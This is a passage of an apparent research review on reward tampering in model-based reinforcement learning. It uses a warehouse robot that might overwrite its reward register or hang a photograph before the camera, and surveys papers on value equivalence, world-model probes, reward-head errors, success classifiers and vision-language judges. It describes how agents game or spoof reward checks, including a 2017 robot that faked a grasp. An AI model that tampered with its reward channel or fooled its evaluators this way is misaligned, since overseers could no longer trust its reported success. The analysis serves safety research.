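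Ni and colleagues instead train an agent with memory to maximise its average return across an ensemble of world models. In the slot-machine example, the agent tries the second arm and stays with it if it pays more. On 33 standard datasets, their method was competitive with leading pessimistic methods and set new records on seven. This agent resembles the one in Cohen's argument much more than MuZero does, because it receives past rewards as input and learns to run tests that distinguish its models. It would test the register only if some model in the ensemble predicted that typing there might increase its reward.

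Their results also complicate the advice to keep rollouts short. Without pessimism, short rollouts led to severe overestimation because they relied heavily on the value head. Rollouts of 64 to 512 steps reduced the overestimation by replacing most of the value head's contribution with predicted rewards. At γ = 0.997, a 512-step rollout would make up to about 270 steps of preparation worthwhile even without a value head, so whether the agent seized control would depend mainly on the world model. But Ni and colleagues cut a rollout off where the ensemble disagrees too much and let the value head estimate the rest, so a rollout that included a seizure would probably end early.

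The effect of pessimistic training may not last once an agent resumes learning. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that more conservative training on fixed data can increase reward hacking during later online training. It tested language models with an ensemble of only three small reward models, so its results are weak evidence about robots that plan. Cohen, who has worked out the theory of pessimistic agents, told Hear This Idea that he was struggling to make them work in practice.

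In Dreamer-type models, an ensemble can also agree on predictions that are wrong. Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, trained such models on four simulated control tasks and compared 50-step imagined rollouts with the results of the same actions in the simulator. When a rollout began in an unfamiliar situation, the ensemble disagreed at first, but the disagreement soon fell to its normal level even as the prediction error grew. The rollouts seemed to drift back towards familiar latent states, and they systematically overestimated reward. Berger and colleagues caution that their evidence for the drift is qualitative. If the drift is real, a rollout that begins with an overwritten register and a bare shelf could end in a latent state that represents a full shelf. The ensemble would then agree on a high reward, and the latent state would contain no trace of the tampering.

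## Tests of trained world models: whether they represent the process that provides reward

An imagined rollout may lack any trace of an overwritten register because the rollout drifted or because the latent state never contained that trace. Training shapes the latent state only through the loss, and MuZero's loss measures only errors in predicted rewards, values and policies. The theory of value equivalence describes how much of the world a model can leave out and still predict values correctly.

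### Value equivalence

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, start from the Bellman operator, which looks one step ahead. For a policy π and any function v that assigns a number to each state, it computes

(T_π v)(s) = E[ r(s, A) + γ v(S′) ]

where A is the action that π picks in state s, and S′ is the state that follows. A learned model has its own version of the operator, T̃_π, which uses the model's rewards and next states in place of the real ones. The model is value equivalent to the environment, with respect to a set Π of policies and a set V of functions, if

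T̃_π v = T_π v for every π in Π and every v in V

Suppose the scoring computer in the warehouse has a lid, which the staff sometimes open to clean the fan. During training, the lid's position never affected a reward. The robot is about to put the last box on the shelf, which earns a reward of 1, and the state that follows is worth 5 whether the lid is open or shut. If the model predicts an open lid with probability *p*, then with γ = 0.9 its update is

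1 + 0.9 × [5*p* + 5(1 − *p*)] = 5.5

The *p* cancels out, so a model that forecasts the lid perfectly, a model that guesses and a model with no lid in its latent state all have the same loss. The result would be different if the robot had learned to reach under an open lid and type a 1. If the state with an open lid were then worth 9, the update would be 5.5 + 3.6*p*, and a model that mispredicted the lid would also mispredict the value.

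A model can leave out less as the sets of policies and functions grow. A warehouse with four states (shelf full or bare, lid open or shut) and two actions has 24 free transition probabilities. A bound proved by Grimm and colleagues implies that matching two independent functions under two sufficiently different policies leaves at most 16 of these probabilities undetermined, and that matching four independent functions leaves none. If the sets contain every policy and every function, the only value-equivalent model is an exact copy of the environment.

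In *Proper Value Equivalence*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021) require only that a model give each policy in a set Π its true long-run value, because a planner doesn't need to match every function. They show that a model can meet this requirement while giving arbitrary dynamics to any part of the state that never affects the value of a policy in Π. One of their models of a simulated four-room grid included diagonal moves that the grid forbids, but its errors balanced out and every policy still had the correct value.

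If Π contains every deterministic policy, planning with such a model produces an optimal policy for the real environment. Grimm and colleagues point out that this guarantee can fail when even one policy is missing, because that policy might be the best one and the model might undervalue it. For a reward maximiser in the warehouse, the missing policy could be the one that overwrites the register.

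MuZero's training covers far fewer policies than the guarantee requires. Grimm and colleagues prove that a low loss implies approximate value equivalence for a single policy, the one that collects the data. Their proof uses a simplified version of MuZero's loss and an assumption about how smooth the value errors are. They also trained MuZero to predict the values of its earlier policies, which slightly raised its median score on 57 Atari games. This change wouldn't add the lid to the robot's model, because none of the robot's earlier policies touched the computer either.

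However, the network might retain the lid's position by accident, even if the loss doesn't require it. For example, an open lid might reflect light onto the shelf, and the encoder might use brightness to count boxes.

### What reconstruction adds

DreamerV3 also has to reproduce the camera image from its latent state. If the lid is in view and sometimes moves, leaving it out of the latent state makes the reproduced image wrong and raises the loss, whether or not the lid matters for reward. The loss rises more when more of the image changes. A lid that covers four pixels of a 64 × 64 image makes up about a thousandth of it, so getting the lid wrong adds little to the loss.

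If the lid is in view but never moves, the decoder can learn to draw it in the same place every time, so the latent state doesn't need to contain it. If the camera never sees the computer, reconstruction doesn't train the model to represent the computer.

TD-MPC2 has no decoder, but it has to predict its own next latent state. *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, 2024) describes a weakness of this kind of loss when events are partly random. Because the encoder determines what the model has to predict, training can lower the loss by making the encoder discard whatever is unpredictable. If the staff opened the lid at random times, this loss would favor a TD-MPC2 encoder that discarded information about the lid opening, even though the camera could see it.

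The table shows what the loss pushes each kind of model to encode about the scoring process.

| The scoring process during training | Value-equivalent model (MuZero) | Reconstruction-based model (DreamerV3) |
|---|---|---|
| Visible, varied, and reward varied with it | Whatever helps to predict reward | Its appearance, and whatever helps to predict reward |
| Visible, varied, with no effect on reward | Nothing | Its appearance |
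| Visible, never changed | Nothing | Nothing |
| Hidden, varied, and reward varied with it | Visible clues to its condition | Visible clues to its condition |
| Hidden, and either never changed or never affected reward | Nothing | Nothing |

If a robot's register was always accurate and nobody ever touched its computer, the robot falls under one of the two "never changed" rows, and neither kind of model can lower its loss by representing the computer. A single accident with the keyboard moves the robot to another row, because reward has then varied with the scoring process. Both kinds of model can then lower their loss by encoding the position of the robot's arm at the moment of the accident.

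### How MuZero's predictions fare away from familiar behaviour

He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) tested how close trained models come to value equivalence in *What model does MuZero learn?* They trained 30 MuZero agents to balance a pole on a cart (Cart Pole), 30 to land a spacecraft (a deterministic version of Lunar Lander), and 20 to play the Atari game Breakout. They then ran the same actions in the learned model and in the real environment and compared the discounted sums of rewards.

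For the policy that had collected the training data, the errors were close to zero over the shortest horizons but grew steadily up to the longest tested (ten steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, five in Breakout). So the models weren't fully value equivalent even for the one policy the theory covers.

He and colleagues also tried every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four actions in the other two environments. The less likely an agent was to choose a sequence, the larger the model's error, and this pattern seemed to become clearer with more training. The errors are absolute values, so they don't show whether the model overrated or underrated the unlikely sequences. The sequences were also all ordinary moves in an unusual order, while a robot's first keystrokes would be much further from its experience.

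To measure how these errors affect planning, He and colleagues removed the value head from the search and estimated each new node's value by playing random moves in the learned model. When they also removed the policy's guidance, the search worked to some degree in Cart Pole but failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. Hamrick and colleagues' experiment with a perfect simulator pointed to the same weakness in the value head. Together, these results suggest that neither the model nor the value head is reliable far from the policy. In Cart Pole, He and colleagues measured smaller errors along the paths of a policy-guided search than along those of an unguided one, so the policy keeps the search where the model is more accurate.

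Jiang shows that the loss itself can be the problem. He analyses a simplified MuZero loss, which rolls the model forward along recorded actions to the end of the episode and scores only the predicted rewards. Suppose a delivery is equally likely to be at the left or right door, and the robot can see which once it reaches the corridor. Opening the correct door earns a reward of 1. In the training data, the robot chose doors at random.

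An accurate model that simulates the delivery at one door or the other fails to match the recording half the time, so its average squared error is 1/2. A wrong model, in which either door always gives a reward of 1/2, is off by 1/2 every time, so its squared error is only 1/4. The loss is therefore lower for the wrong model, even with unlimited data. A robot that looks before it chooses a door would get a reward of 1, but the wrong model predicts only 1/2 for this policy. A similar error could halve the predicted value of a tampering plan that depended on reacting to what the robot found in the computer room.

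His other counterexample uses a deterministic environment. At every step the agent goes left or right, and at the end it receives 1 if its last move was left and 0 if it was right. The wrong model predicts the correct reward for every sequence except going right every time, for which it predicts 100. If the agent explores at random for 20 steps per episode, it produces that sequence about once in a million episodes. After 10,000 episodes there is about a 1% chance that the data contain it, so the wrong model almost certainly has the same loss as the true one. A planner that considered going right every time would choose it and receive 0.

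The agent in this example has practised both moves thousands of times, and only the combination is new. Jiang notes that a loss for predicting the next state would need far less data, because the wrong model passes through states that never occur. This favours observation prediction, at least when the observations reveal the relevant states. But the example shows only that a false prediction of reward can survive training. A false prediction of zero can survive just as easily, so the loss alone doesn't determine whether the agent will expect reward from an untried route to the keyboard.

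### Decoding MuZero's latent states

In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) turned latent states back into pictures to see what the states contain. They trained five MuZero agents, each with a decoder, on 9×9 Go, Gomoku (a game of placing five stones in a row), Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong. In the Atari games they also trained predicted latent states to match encoded ones. The decoder and the matching both shape the latent states, so these agents combine features from the table's two columns, and plain MuZero's latent states may well retain less information.

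The decoder placed the stones correctly for board positions like those in recent games. In Atari it drew most outlines correctly but left out the ball in Breakout and blurred the ghosts in Ms. Pacman. It did worse on situations from early in training, which the final agents no longer encountered, and sometimes left out bricks, ghosts or the ball. The pictures also got worse as the model predicted further ahead. The displayed score tended to blur in all three Atari games, even though the agent's reward in Breakout and Ms. Pacman is the change in that score.

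The agents played about equally well whether or not the decoded pictures were accurate. In Breakout, with the added matching of latent states, the average score was 384 with a reconstruction weight of 1 and 359 with a weight of 25, but Guei and colleagues got reasonably accurate pictures only at weights of about 25 or more. This fits the theory that MuZero can do without much of what is on the screen, but doesn't prove it, because a low weight also slows the decoder's training, so the latent states may have contained some of the detail missing from the pictures.

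The Gomoku agent also provides rare evidence of how a value head treats situations that can't occur. Its search tree contained moves made after the game was over. The decoded boards became blurred for these moves, but the values stayed accurate for about ten steps beyond the end. In one branch, White completed five in a row after Black had already won, and the value still favoured Black.

An unfamiliar latent state thus doesn't have to produce an arbitrary score. Here the model kept predicting the earlier result, which was correct because the game had been decided. If a robot's model did the same after an imagined overwrite, it might give the bare shelf roughly the same value as before, so going to the keyboard would add little to a plan's predicted value. This is speculation from one board game, in which the search regularly runs past the end of play.

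### Probing models that predict what they see

A probe is a small network that researchers train to predict a known quantity, such as the position of a ball, from the latent states of a frozen model. They often report its accuracy as R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average, and negative for anything worse.

In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) probed two models that learn to predict the game screen, IRIS and DIAMOND, on 10,000 frames each from Breakout and Pong. In Breakout, a linear probe recovered the ball's horizontal position with an R² of 0.85 from IRIS and 0.81 from DIAMOND. The same kind of probe scored −1.31 on the raw pixels, so the models had encoded the position in a form that was easier to decode linearly than the pixels.

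The Breakout score is closer to the warehouse register, and probes predicted it from both models with an R² of 1.00. But a probe on the raw pixels reached 0.9998, because the score is displayed on the screen. The result therefore shows that the models retained a visible number, but is no evidence that they connected it with reward.

Zhang also tested whether IRIS uses what the probes find. Pushing IRIS's internal state along a probe's direction changed its predictions, and stronger pushes changed them more, with a correlation of at least 0.96. But stronger pushes in almost any direction might have a larger effect, and Zhang describes the method as coarse. Zhang also replaced each of the 16 patches that IRIS divides the screen into. Replacing the patch that contained the score disrupted the predictions most, but that patch also contained bricks, so the result can't be attributed to the score.

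A visible, useful feature can still be hard to recover from a world model's latent states. *LeWorldModel* (2026) introduced LeWM, a world model that learns by predicting its own latent states, without reconstruction or reward. The paper reports that probes of LeWM and two other latent models had difficulty recovering the orientation of a block that a simulated robot handles. In a different task, LeWM planned worse than one of the models it was compared with, although its latent states were at least as informative.

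Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, tested DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM against a much stricter standard than value equivalence. Let f be the environment's true dynamics, f̂ the learned dynamics and r the map from a real state *s* to its latent state. They call a model faithful if

f̂(r(s), a) = r(f(s, a)) for every state *s* and action *a*

and if different real states always have different latent states. Under this definition, a warehouse model that merged an open lid with a shut one would be unfaithful, even if it never made an error about reward.

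They trained each model four times on each of three simple control tasks, then gave it recorded sequences of random actions. They again used R² to compare the latent states each model predicted with those it encoded from the real observations. In a version of Cart Pole where the agent must first swing the pole upright, the results after ten steps were as follows.

| Model | Trained on exact positions and velocities | Trained on images |
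|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 95% | 64% |
| TD-MPC2 | 97% | 30% |
| LeWM | 100% | 97% |

DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 could nevertheless solve tasks from images, whereas LeWM, which had the most consistent predictions, earned a reward of only 151 on this task, compared with 757 when given exact states. Success at a task is thus poor evidence that an agent models its surroundings accurately. Positions were fairly easy to recover with the probes in all three models, but velocities, which no single image shows, were harder. When Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider supplied the velocities directly, TD-MPC2's result rose from 30% to 81%, but its reward hardly changed.

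The random actions probably took the agents into situations they had rarely met in training, so the test may understate how well the models predict ordinary behaviour. But accuracy in rarely visited situations matters more for tampering. The tasks are also deliberately simple, with only a handful of state variables, and Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider present their results as counterexamples, not as evidence about every latent model.

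### Representing the process and predicting what happens when it changes

In all of these experiments, reward came from a simulator that the agent could affect only by doing the task. The experiments therefore can't establish whether a planner would represent a reward register that it could overwrite.

A probe for the register would also be misleading if researchers trained and tested it only on untampered data. In that data, the register holds 1 exactly when the shelf is full, so a probe could predict the register's value perfectly even if the latent state contained only the shelf. Researchers would need recordings in which the two don't match, such as an empty shelf with a 1 in the register. A probe that had only learned to detect whether the shelf is full would get all of these wrong.

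A probe that passed this test would show only that the latent state records the register's present condition. The robot can plan an overwrite only if its model also predicts that typing changes the number. DreamerV3 could represent an open lid in detail because the camera shows it, and still predict that typing under the lid does nothing. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider demonstrate the difference with an artificial model of the same pole task. They kept its description of the present state exact but added noise to its predictions of the next state. The probes still scored a perfect 1, but the planner's reward fell.

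Conversely, a value-equivalent model can predict a gain from tampering without representing the register separately. Suppose the robot has had enough accidents with the keyboard to learn that a typed-in 1 stays in the register. MuZero may then give this situation nearly the same latent state as a shelf that will stay full, provided the rewards, values and best actions are similar. A probe would find no separate representation of the register, but the planner would score the overwrite highly. The lack of such a representation is therefore reassuring only if the model also predicts no gain from tampering.

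Designers can make a model represent a chosen feature. In a game about a flying bird, *Improving World Models using Deep Supervision with Linear Probes* (2025) added a probe's error to the training loss. The features the probe covered, including the bird's height and speed, became easier to decode, and the model's predictions drifted less in some situations. Applied to the register, the method could help the staff notice an imagined overwrite before the robot carried it out. It would also give the world model a better basis for predicting what an overwrite does, something an agent trained without such a label might never learn.

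The reward head also has to use the information. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Perception into Imagination*, built DreamerV3-based agents that search for targets in a maze, and gave each agent a running record of where it had seen them. Every agent had to encode this record and reconstruct it. The researchers measured how much more reward the agent predicted around the moment of reaching a target than at other times. In agents whose reward head had no direct access to the record, this measure averaged 0.482 for visible targets and 0.154 for targets out of view. When the reward head received the record directly, updated for the agent's imagined movements, the averages rose to 0.679 and 0.587.

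The low figure could mean that the latent dynamics lost track of the remembered target, or that the reward head made little use of it. In either case, the agent had the information and training had pushed the latent state to retain it, but it had little effect on the predicted reward.

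## Experiments with learned reward predictors: observations that only look like success

A reward head that makes no use of remembered information has only the present observation to go on. Let o be the wall camera's picture, e the encoder and R the reward head. The predicted reward is then

r̂ = R(e(o))

If the warehouse robot hangs up a photograph that makes the camera record the same pixels as a full shelf would, the observation o is the same in both cases, and so is the predicted reward r̂. More training, a larger network or an ensemble can't separate the two cases, because the input would still be the same in both.

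Only additional input can help, such as a second camera that could show the bare shelf from another angle. A latent state with memory could also record the moment when the robot raised the photograph, and the head could then predict less reward. But that memory may be short. A robot with MuZero's 32-screen Atari encoder would lose the evidence after 32 steps. Even with different input, the head may not predict less reward, since nothing in untampered data trains the head to treat a photograph as relevant to reward.

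Most fakes are imperfect. A photograph, for example, may reflect a lamp or stay bright when the warehouse gets dark. The training data contains no such flaws, so the only way to find out how a trained network scores a flawed photograph is to test it.

Researchers have run related tests since at least 2017, but mostly on model-free agents, which have no world model and train on the scores a separate network gives to what they have done. In a planner, the reward head scores imagined latent states, so the score for an observation that only looks like success also depends on the world model.

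### How selection turns errors into overestimates

A planner compares many plans and picks the one with the highest score, so it tends to overestimate the value of the plan it picks, even when scoring errors average zero. Suppose 1000 plans are all worth 0, and their scores contain independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The largest of 1000 such errors is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest score is about 0.97 on average. If the search also includes a plan that is actually worth 0.9 and scores it exactly, at least one worthless plan scores higher 74% of the time.

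| Worthless plans compared | Average score of the best one |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 0.75 |
| 1000 | 0.97 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.46 |

The effect grows slowly with the number of plans, and it is weaker when plans share errors. If half the variance is common to all 1000 plans, the best one looks worth only 0.69.

Unfamiliar plans have an advantage in this selection if the head's errors about them are larger. Suppose ten of the 1000 plans put something in front of the camera, and the standard deviation of the head's errors for those ten is 1. The best of the ten scores 1.54 on average, and the search picks one of them more than four times in five. This happens even if the head does not overrate fakes on average. Harmless plans that were equally unfamiliar would have the same advantage, as in other cases of model exploitation.

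### Early experiments with human judgements

The best-known case of a robot that faked success comes from work on learning rewards from people. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which they preferred. A reward predictor then learned to explain the answers. If the predicted rewards in the two clips add up to S₁ and S₂, it gives the first clip a probability of

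e^S₁ / (e^S₁ + e^S₂)

of being the preferred one, so a difference of 1 between the sums corresponds to a probability of 73%. The agents were model-free learners that trained on the predicted reward. With 700 human comparisons per task, they nearly matched agents trained on the actual reward in eight simulated robotics tasks.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a blog post about the same project, describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed its manipulator between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. This spoofed the observation without a photograph. The researchers dealt with the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the evaluators judge depth.

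However, the false grasp fooled the people, and the predictor learned from their mistaken approval. Its high score for the false grasp correctly predicted their judgement. We can therefore infer little from this example about a predictor whose training labels were all correct, like the warehouse robot's. The example does show that human feedback does not protect against spoofing if the people see only what the camera sees.

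Another experiment by Christiano and colleagues is closer to that situation. They used accurate, computer-generated comparisons but collected them only at the beginning of training, so the comparisons covered only the clumsy play of an early agent. In the video game Pong, the resulting predictor sometimes led the agent to avoid losing points without trying to score, and the agent repeated the same volley endlessly. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people need to keep giving feedback while the agent learns.

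### Success classifiers and their repair

A success classifier is a simpler kind of reward predictor. Designers train a network to distinguish pictures of the finished task from pictures of failures. The reward is the probability of success that the network outputs.

*Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) tested how much the choice of failures matters. The baseline classifier was trained on failures from an agent that acted at random. The paper's own method, VICE, kept adding states that the current agent had reached, and treated these as failures. Both used model-free learning. The table gives each method's average final distance from the goal over five runs, using the version that rewards being at the goal at every step.

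| Task | Classifier with random failures | VICE | Actual success signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steer a point through a maze | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Walk a four-legged robot to a spot 3 m away | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Push a cylinder to a target | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

The walking robot hardly got closer to its goal with the baseline classifier. Fu and colleagues warn that agents can exploit such classifiers, but the distances alone don't prove that this robot did. Training with VICE also worked better than training with the actual success signal on two tasks, apparently because VICE's scores rose gradually as the robot approached the goal. The baseline may have failed partly because it gave too little guidance of this kind.

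A small example shows why it helps to include the agent's own states as failures. Suppose the designers supply 100 pictures of full shelves, and the robot contributes 100 pictures that count as failures, 60 of a flawed photograph and 40 of a shelf it has really filled. The best possible classifier outputs the share of successes among pictures that look alike. It gives the flawed photograph 0 and the full shelf 100/140, or 0.71, so the robot has a reason to go back to filling the shelf. If the photograph is perfect, all 200 pictures look alike and the classifier gives each of them 0.5, so the repair lowers the scores of both the fake and the real shelf.

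*End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019) applied the idea to real robots, again with a model-free learner. At regular intervals, the system picked the state with the highest predicted probability of success since the last query and asked a person whether it was a success. In their experiments, this worked better than asking about the states where the classifier was least certain. The policy is trained to reach states with high scores, so a false success is harmful only if its score is high. With 25 to 75 such questions per run, robots learned to place books on a shelf, push a mug onto a coaster and drape a cloth after one to four hours of practice.

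This method would probably catch a flawed photograph soon after the robot hung it up, but no one could label the result before then. Because the person labels the result from a camera image, a perfect photograph would get the label "success", as the false grasp did.

ReQueST, which Siddharth Reddy and colleagues proposed in 2019, collects labels for states before the agent visits them. It uses a learned world model to generate imagined rollouts that are likely to expose errors in the reward model. Some rollouts have an unusually high or low predicted reward, some produce disagreement within an ensemble of reward models, and others differ from everything labelled so far. A person labels the rollouts, the reward model learns from the labels, and the process repeats. In tests with simulated users on a navigation task and a car-racing game, ReQueST corrected reward hacking before the agent acted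 in the environment. In 2022, Matthew Rahtz and colleagues tested it with human contractors on a three-dimensional collecting task, and reported about a tenth as much unsafe behaviour as with standard reinforcement learning.

ReQueST is the fix most relevant to planners, because its reward model learns from the same kind of imagined states that a planner would use it to score. A person who watches the whole rollout can also see the robot hang up the photograph, even if the final frame looks exactly like a full shelf. But the reward model could learn from that person's label only if its input included the earlier steps. ReQueST can also get labels only for events that its world model can depict. A world model trained only on box-carrying might render the photograph as a blur, or as a real full shelf.

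### Reward heads that miss real rewards

A planner's reward head can also make the opposite error and miss rewards that the agent does receive. *DreamSmooth* (Lee, Abbeel and Lee, 2023) compared the reward head's predictions in DreamerV3 with the rewards the agent received, and found that the head often predicted no reward when a rare, large one arrived. In Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, it missed most of the rewards for achievements such as collecting water or mining diamonds.

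Their explanation is about timing. Suppose the robot gets a single reward of 1 when it places the last box. A head that predicts this reward one step early is wrong by 1 at two steps, for a total squared error of 2. A head that always predicts 0 is wrong by 1 at only one step, for a total of 1. If the head can't detect the exact moment from the camera image, it gets a lower error by always predicting 0. DreamerV3 uses a different loss, but Lee and colleagues found reward prediction still difficult with that loss and two common alternatives. Larger reward heads made almost no difference.

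DreamSmooth spreads each reward over neighbouring steps before training. If smoothing turns the robot's reward into 1/9 at each of nine steps, a prediction that comes one step early has a squared error of 2/81, or 0.02, while a prediction of 0 throughout has an error of 9/81, or 0.11. The head now gets a lower error by predicting the reward at roughly the right time. In Crafter, smoothing improved the prediction rate for 15 of the 19 achievements that agents reached.

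The missed rewards affected behaviour. In a series of tasks for a simulated robot at a desk, the head didn't reliably detect when the second task was complete, so the agent got stuck after learning the first. With smoothing, agents did much better on this series and on two other tasks with rare rewards. On a task where a robotic hand turns a block, smoothing also improved two other agents with learned models, including TD-MPC, the predecessor of TD-MPC2.

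In Crafter, however, two of the three kinds of smoothing made the agent perform worse, even though more of its predictions were right. Both require the reward head to predict rewards before they arrive, and Lee and colleagues suspect this caused false predictions of reward. They tested this with smoothing that spread rewards only to later steps, so the head never had to anticipate them. With this version, the agent made fewer false predictions and performed better. Each comparison used only a few runs, but the results suggest that a reward head trained to miss fewer rewards may also predict more rewards that don't exist.

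DreamSmooth, unlike the experiments with classifiers, gives direct evidence about planners and agents that train in imagination. It suggests that a single accident with the keyboard might not teach the reward head much, because the head tends to miss a lone 1 at an unpredictable moment. But a photograph that stays in front of the camera produces a 1 at every step, so the head doesn't have to predict an exact moment. The robot's ordinary reward for a full shelf is also a 1 at every step, so this kind of error gives little reason to expect a low score for a convincing photograph.

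### Vision-language models as judges of robots

Researchers now commonly use vision-language models, which take pictures and text as input and answer in text, to judge whether a robot has succeeded, and they use these judgments as rewards. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 of these models on 2,197 recorded attempts by robot arms from 14 public sources. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a model classifies correctly, so guessing scores 0.50.

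The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77. The models did well when they could judge the outcome by which object had moved. When success depended on physical contact, as in fitting parts into an assembly board, no model scored above 0.60. Cropping the recording to the region that determined the outcome raised the best model's score by only 2.3 percentage points.

Some of the errors resemble the false grasp of 2017. In one recording, a robot tried to pick up some grapes, but its gripper never closed. From one camera the grapes appeared to be in the gripper, while two others showed them still on the table. Gemma-4-31B-it, the second-best model, received all three views and answered that the robot had succeeded. So although a predictor needs additional cameras to detect a perfect fake, they don't guarantee that it will detect even a poor one.

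Navasardyan and colleagues believe that the models lean towards "success" when the evidence is ambiguous. They base this on an informal reading of one model's reasoning, and the scores only partly support it. On a source with 30 failures and no successes, Gemini 3 Flash correctly labelled 12 of the failures in the main test and 17 in a later one, while RoboReward-8B, a model trained to score robots, correctly labelled none. But RoboFAC-7B, another specialised model, made the opposite error. On a set of 30 failures and 30 successes, it labelled all the failures and 28 of the successes as failures.

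Specialised training seems to help mainly on data similar to the training set. All five specialised models scored below the general models they were built from, some only slightly. *RoboReward* (2026), which introduced RoboReward-8B and a smaller version, ranks the two models first and fourth out of 22 on its own benchmark, but RoboReward-8B scored only 0.62 in FailBench. The two tests differ in that RoboReward grades attempts on a scale, while FailBench reduces the grades to success or failure. An imperfect model can still be useful for training. For example, real robots trained on RoboReward-8B's scores succeeded more often than those trained on scores from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a larger company's robotics model, though less often than those trained on human scores.

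No robot in FailBench learned from the judges' verdicts, so the 0.77 accuracy was measured on attempts that had not been selected for passing. If a judge passes 23% of failed attempts and a robot tries ten different ways of failing, there is a 93% chance that at least one passes, assuming the errors are independent. A learner rewarded by this judge could then repeat the one that passed. The recordings also show ordinary failures rather than attempts to mislead a camera, and the judges score finished attempts, whereas a planner's reward head scores imagined ones. FailBench is therefore better evidence of how often current networks mistake apparent success for real success than of how a Dreamer-like head would score a photograph.

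### Reward prediction in unfamiliar surroundings

Leike and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 that machine learning performs poorly outside its training data, though they expected reward models to become accurate enough in practice. A recent experiment measures the problem for agents that act through text. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States*, trained language models to predict how close an agent was to its goal in five environments, including AlfWorld, which simulates household chores, and WebShop, which simulates online shopping. They measured the error as

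D = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

where ρ is the correlation between predicted and actual rewards. Perfectly correlated predictions have an error of 0, and uncorrelated ones have an error of 0.71.

| Trained on | Error in AlfWorld | Error in WebShop | Error in TextWorld, a text adventure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlfWorld | 0.21 | 0.62 | 0.41 |
| WebShop | 0.71 | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| All five environments | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.18 |

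The predictions of the model trained on AlfWorld had a correlation of 0.91 with the actual rewards there, but only 0.24 in WebShop. The model trained on WebShop did no better than chance in either of the other environments shown. Overall, Shen and colleagues report that the error rose by 138% in new environments. Training on all five environments solved most of the problem, but only because the model had then seen them all. The equivalent for the warehouse robot would be training on correctly labeled examples of tampered states.

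These predictors are language models that read descriptions, so the size of the increase may not carry over to reward heads on the latent states of a game or robot. The measure also does not show whether predictions are too high or too low on average. A reward head equally unreliable about photographs might give low scores to all of them, or overrate only the few that a search would then pick.

Shen and colleagues' alternative, StateFactory, predicts reward without training a reward predictor. A language model turns each observation into a list of objects and their properties, and the predicted reward is how similar this list is to a description of the goal. Its average error was 60% lower than that of an existing reward model that also had no training in these environments, and 8% lower than that of a language model asked to score progress directly. StateFactory doesn't depend on reward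 data from one environment, but its list still comes from the observations. If a similar system for pictures described the photograph as a shelf with the property "full", that description would match the goal perfectly.

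## Experiments with learned predictors: interventions on the reward channel that training never showed

Overwriting the register, unlike putting a photograph in front of the wall camera, leaves the bare shelf in the camera's image, perhaps with something new beside it, such as a gripper on the keyboard. The predicted reward then depends on how the network extrapolates.

If the robot sees only the shelf, its picture is the same before and after the register is overwritten, so its reward head keeps predicting 0. The outcome is less certain if the robot can also see the register's value. Suppose its camera can see a small display above the shelf that shows the register's number. Throughout training, the display showed 1 when the shelf was full and 0 when it wasn't.

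### Dividing the credit between shelf and display

Let *s* be 1 for a full shelf and 0 for a bare one, let *d* be the number on the display, and let the reward head be a weighted sum:

r̂ = w_s · s + w_d · d

The training data contain only two situations: *s* = *d* = 1 with a reward of 1, and *s* = *d* = 0 with a reward of 0. Any two weights that add up to 1 fit these data perfectly. Weights of 1 and 0 correspond to the distal hypothesis, that reward depends on the shelf, and weights of 0 and 1 correspond to the proximal one.

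Networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to lower the error. Because *s* and *d* are always equal, weights that both start at zero change equally at every step and end at 1/2. This is also the fit with the smallest sum of squared weights, called the least-norm fit.

A display forced to 1 over an empty shelf then scores 0.5, and one forced to 10 scores 5, compared with 1 for a full shelf. Even a score of 0.5 could be enough to make the robot tamper. Without tampering, it averages only 0.3 per step because the shelf is often not full, whereas a display stuck at 1 would score 0.5 at every step.

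The result changes if the encoder represents a full shelf by 3 instead of 1. The weights must now satisfy 3w_s + w_d = 1, and the least-norm fit is 0.3 for the shelf and 0.1 for the display. The forced displays score 0.1 and 1. Typing in a 1 no longer beats honest work, but typing in a 4 does, because it scores 0.4 per step.

This difference in scale can come from how much of the image each object covers. Suppose a linear head reads raw pixels, 900 from the shelf and 100 from the display. If all 1000 pixels change by the same amount when the shelf fills, they all get the same weight, so the display again gets a tenth of the credit. If the camera were close enough to the display to reverse these proportions, a forced 1 would score 0.9.

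A network with several layers can also combine the two features. It could predict reward only when the shelf is full and the display shows 1, or whenever either is true. Both rules fit the training data, but when the display is forced to show 1 and the shelf is not full, the first rule predicts 0 and the second predicts 1. *Diversify and Disambiguate* and later work study the same problem in classification, where an irrelevant attribute matches the correct label in every training example. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) points out that a classifier trained in the ordinary way may then learn the irrelevant attribute if the algorithm's inductive bias, its preference among rules that fit equally well, favours it.

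### Bounded and transformed outputs

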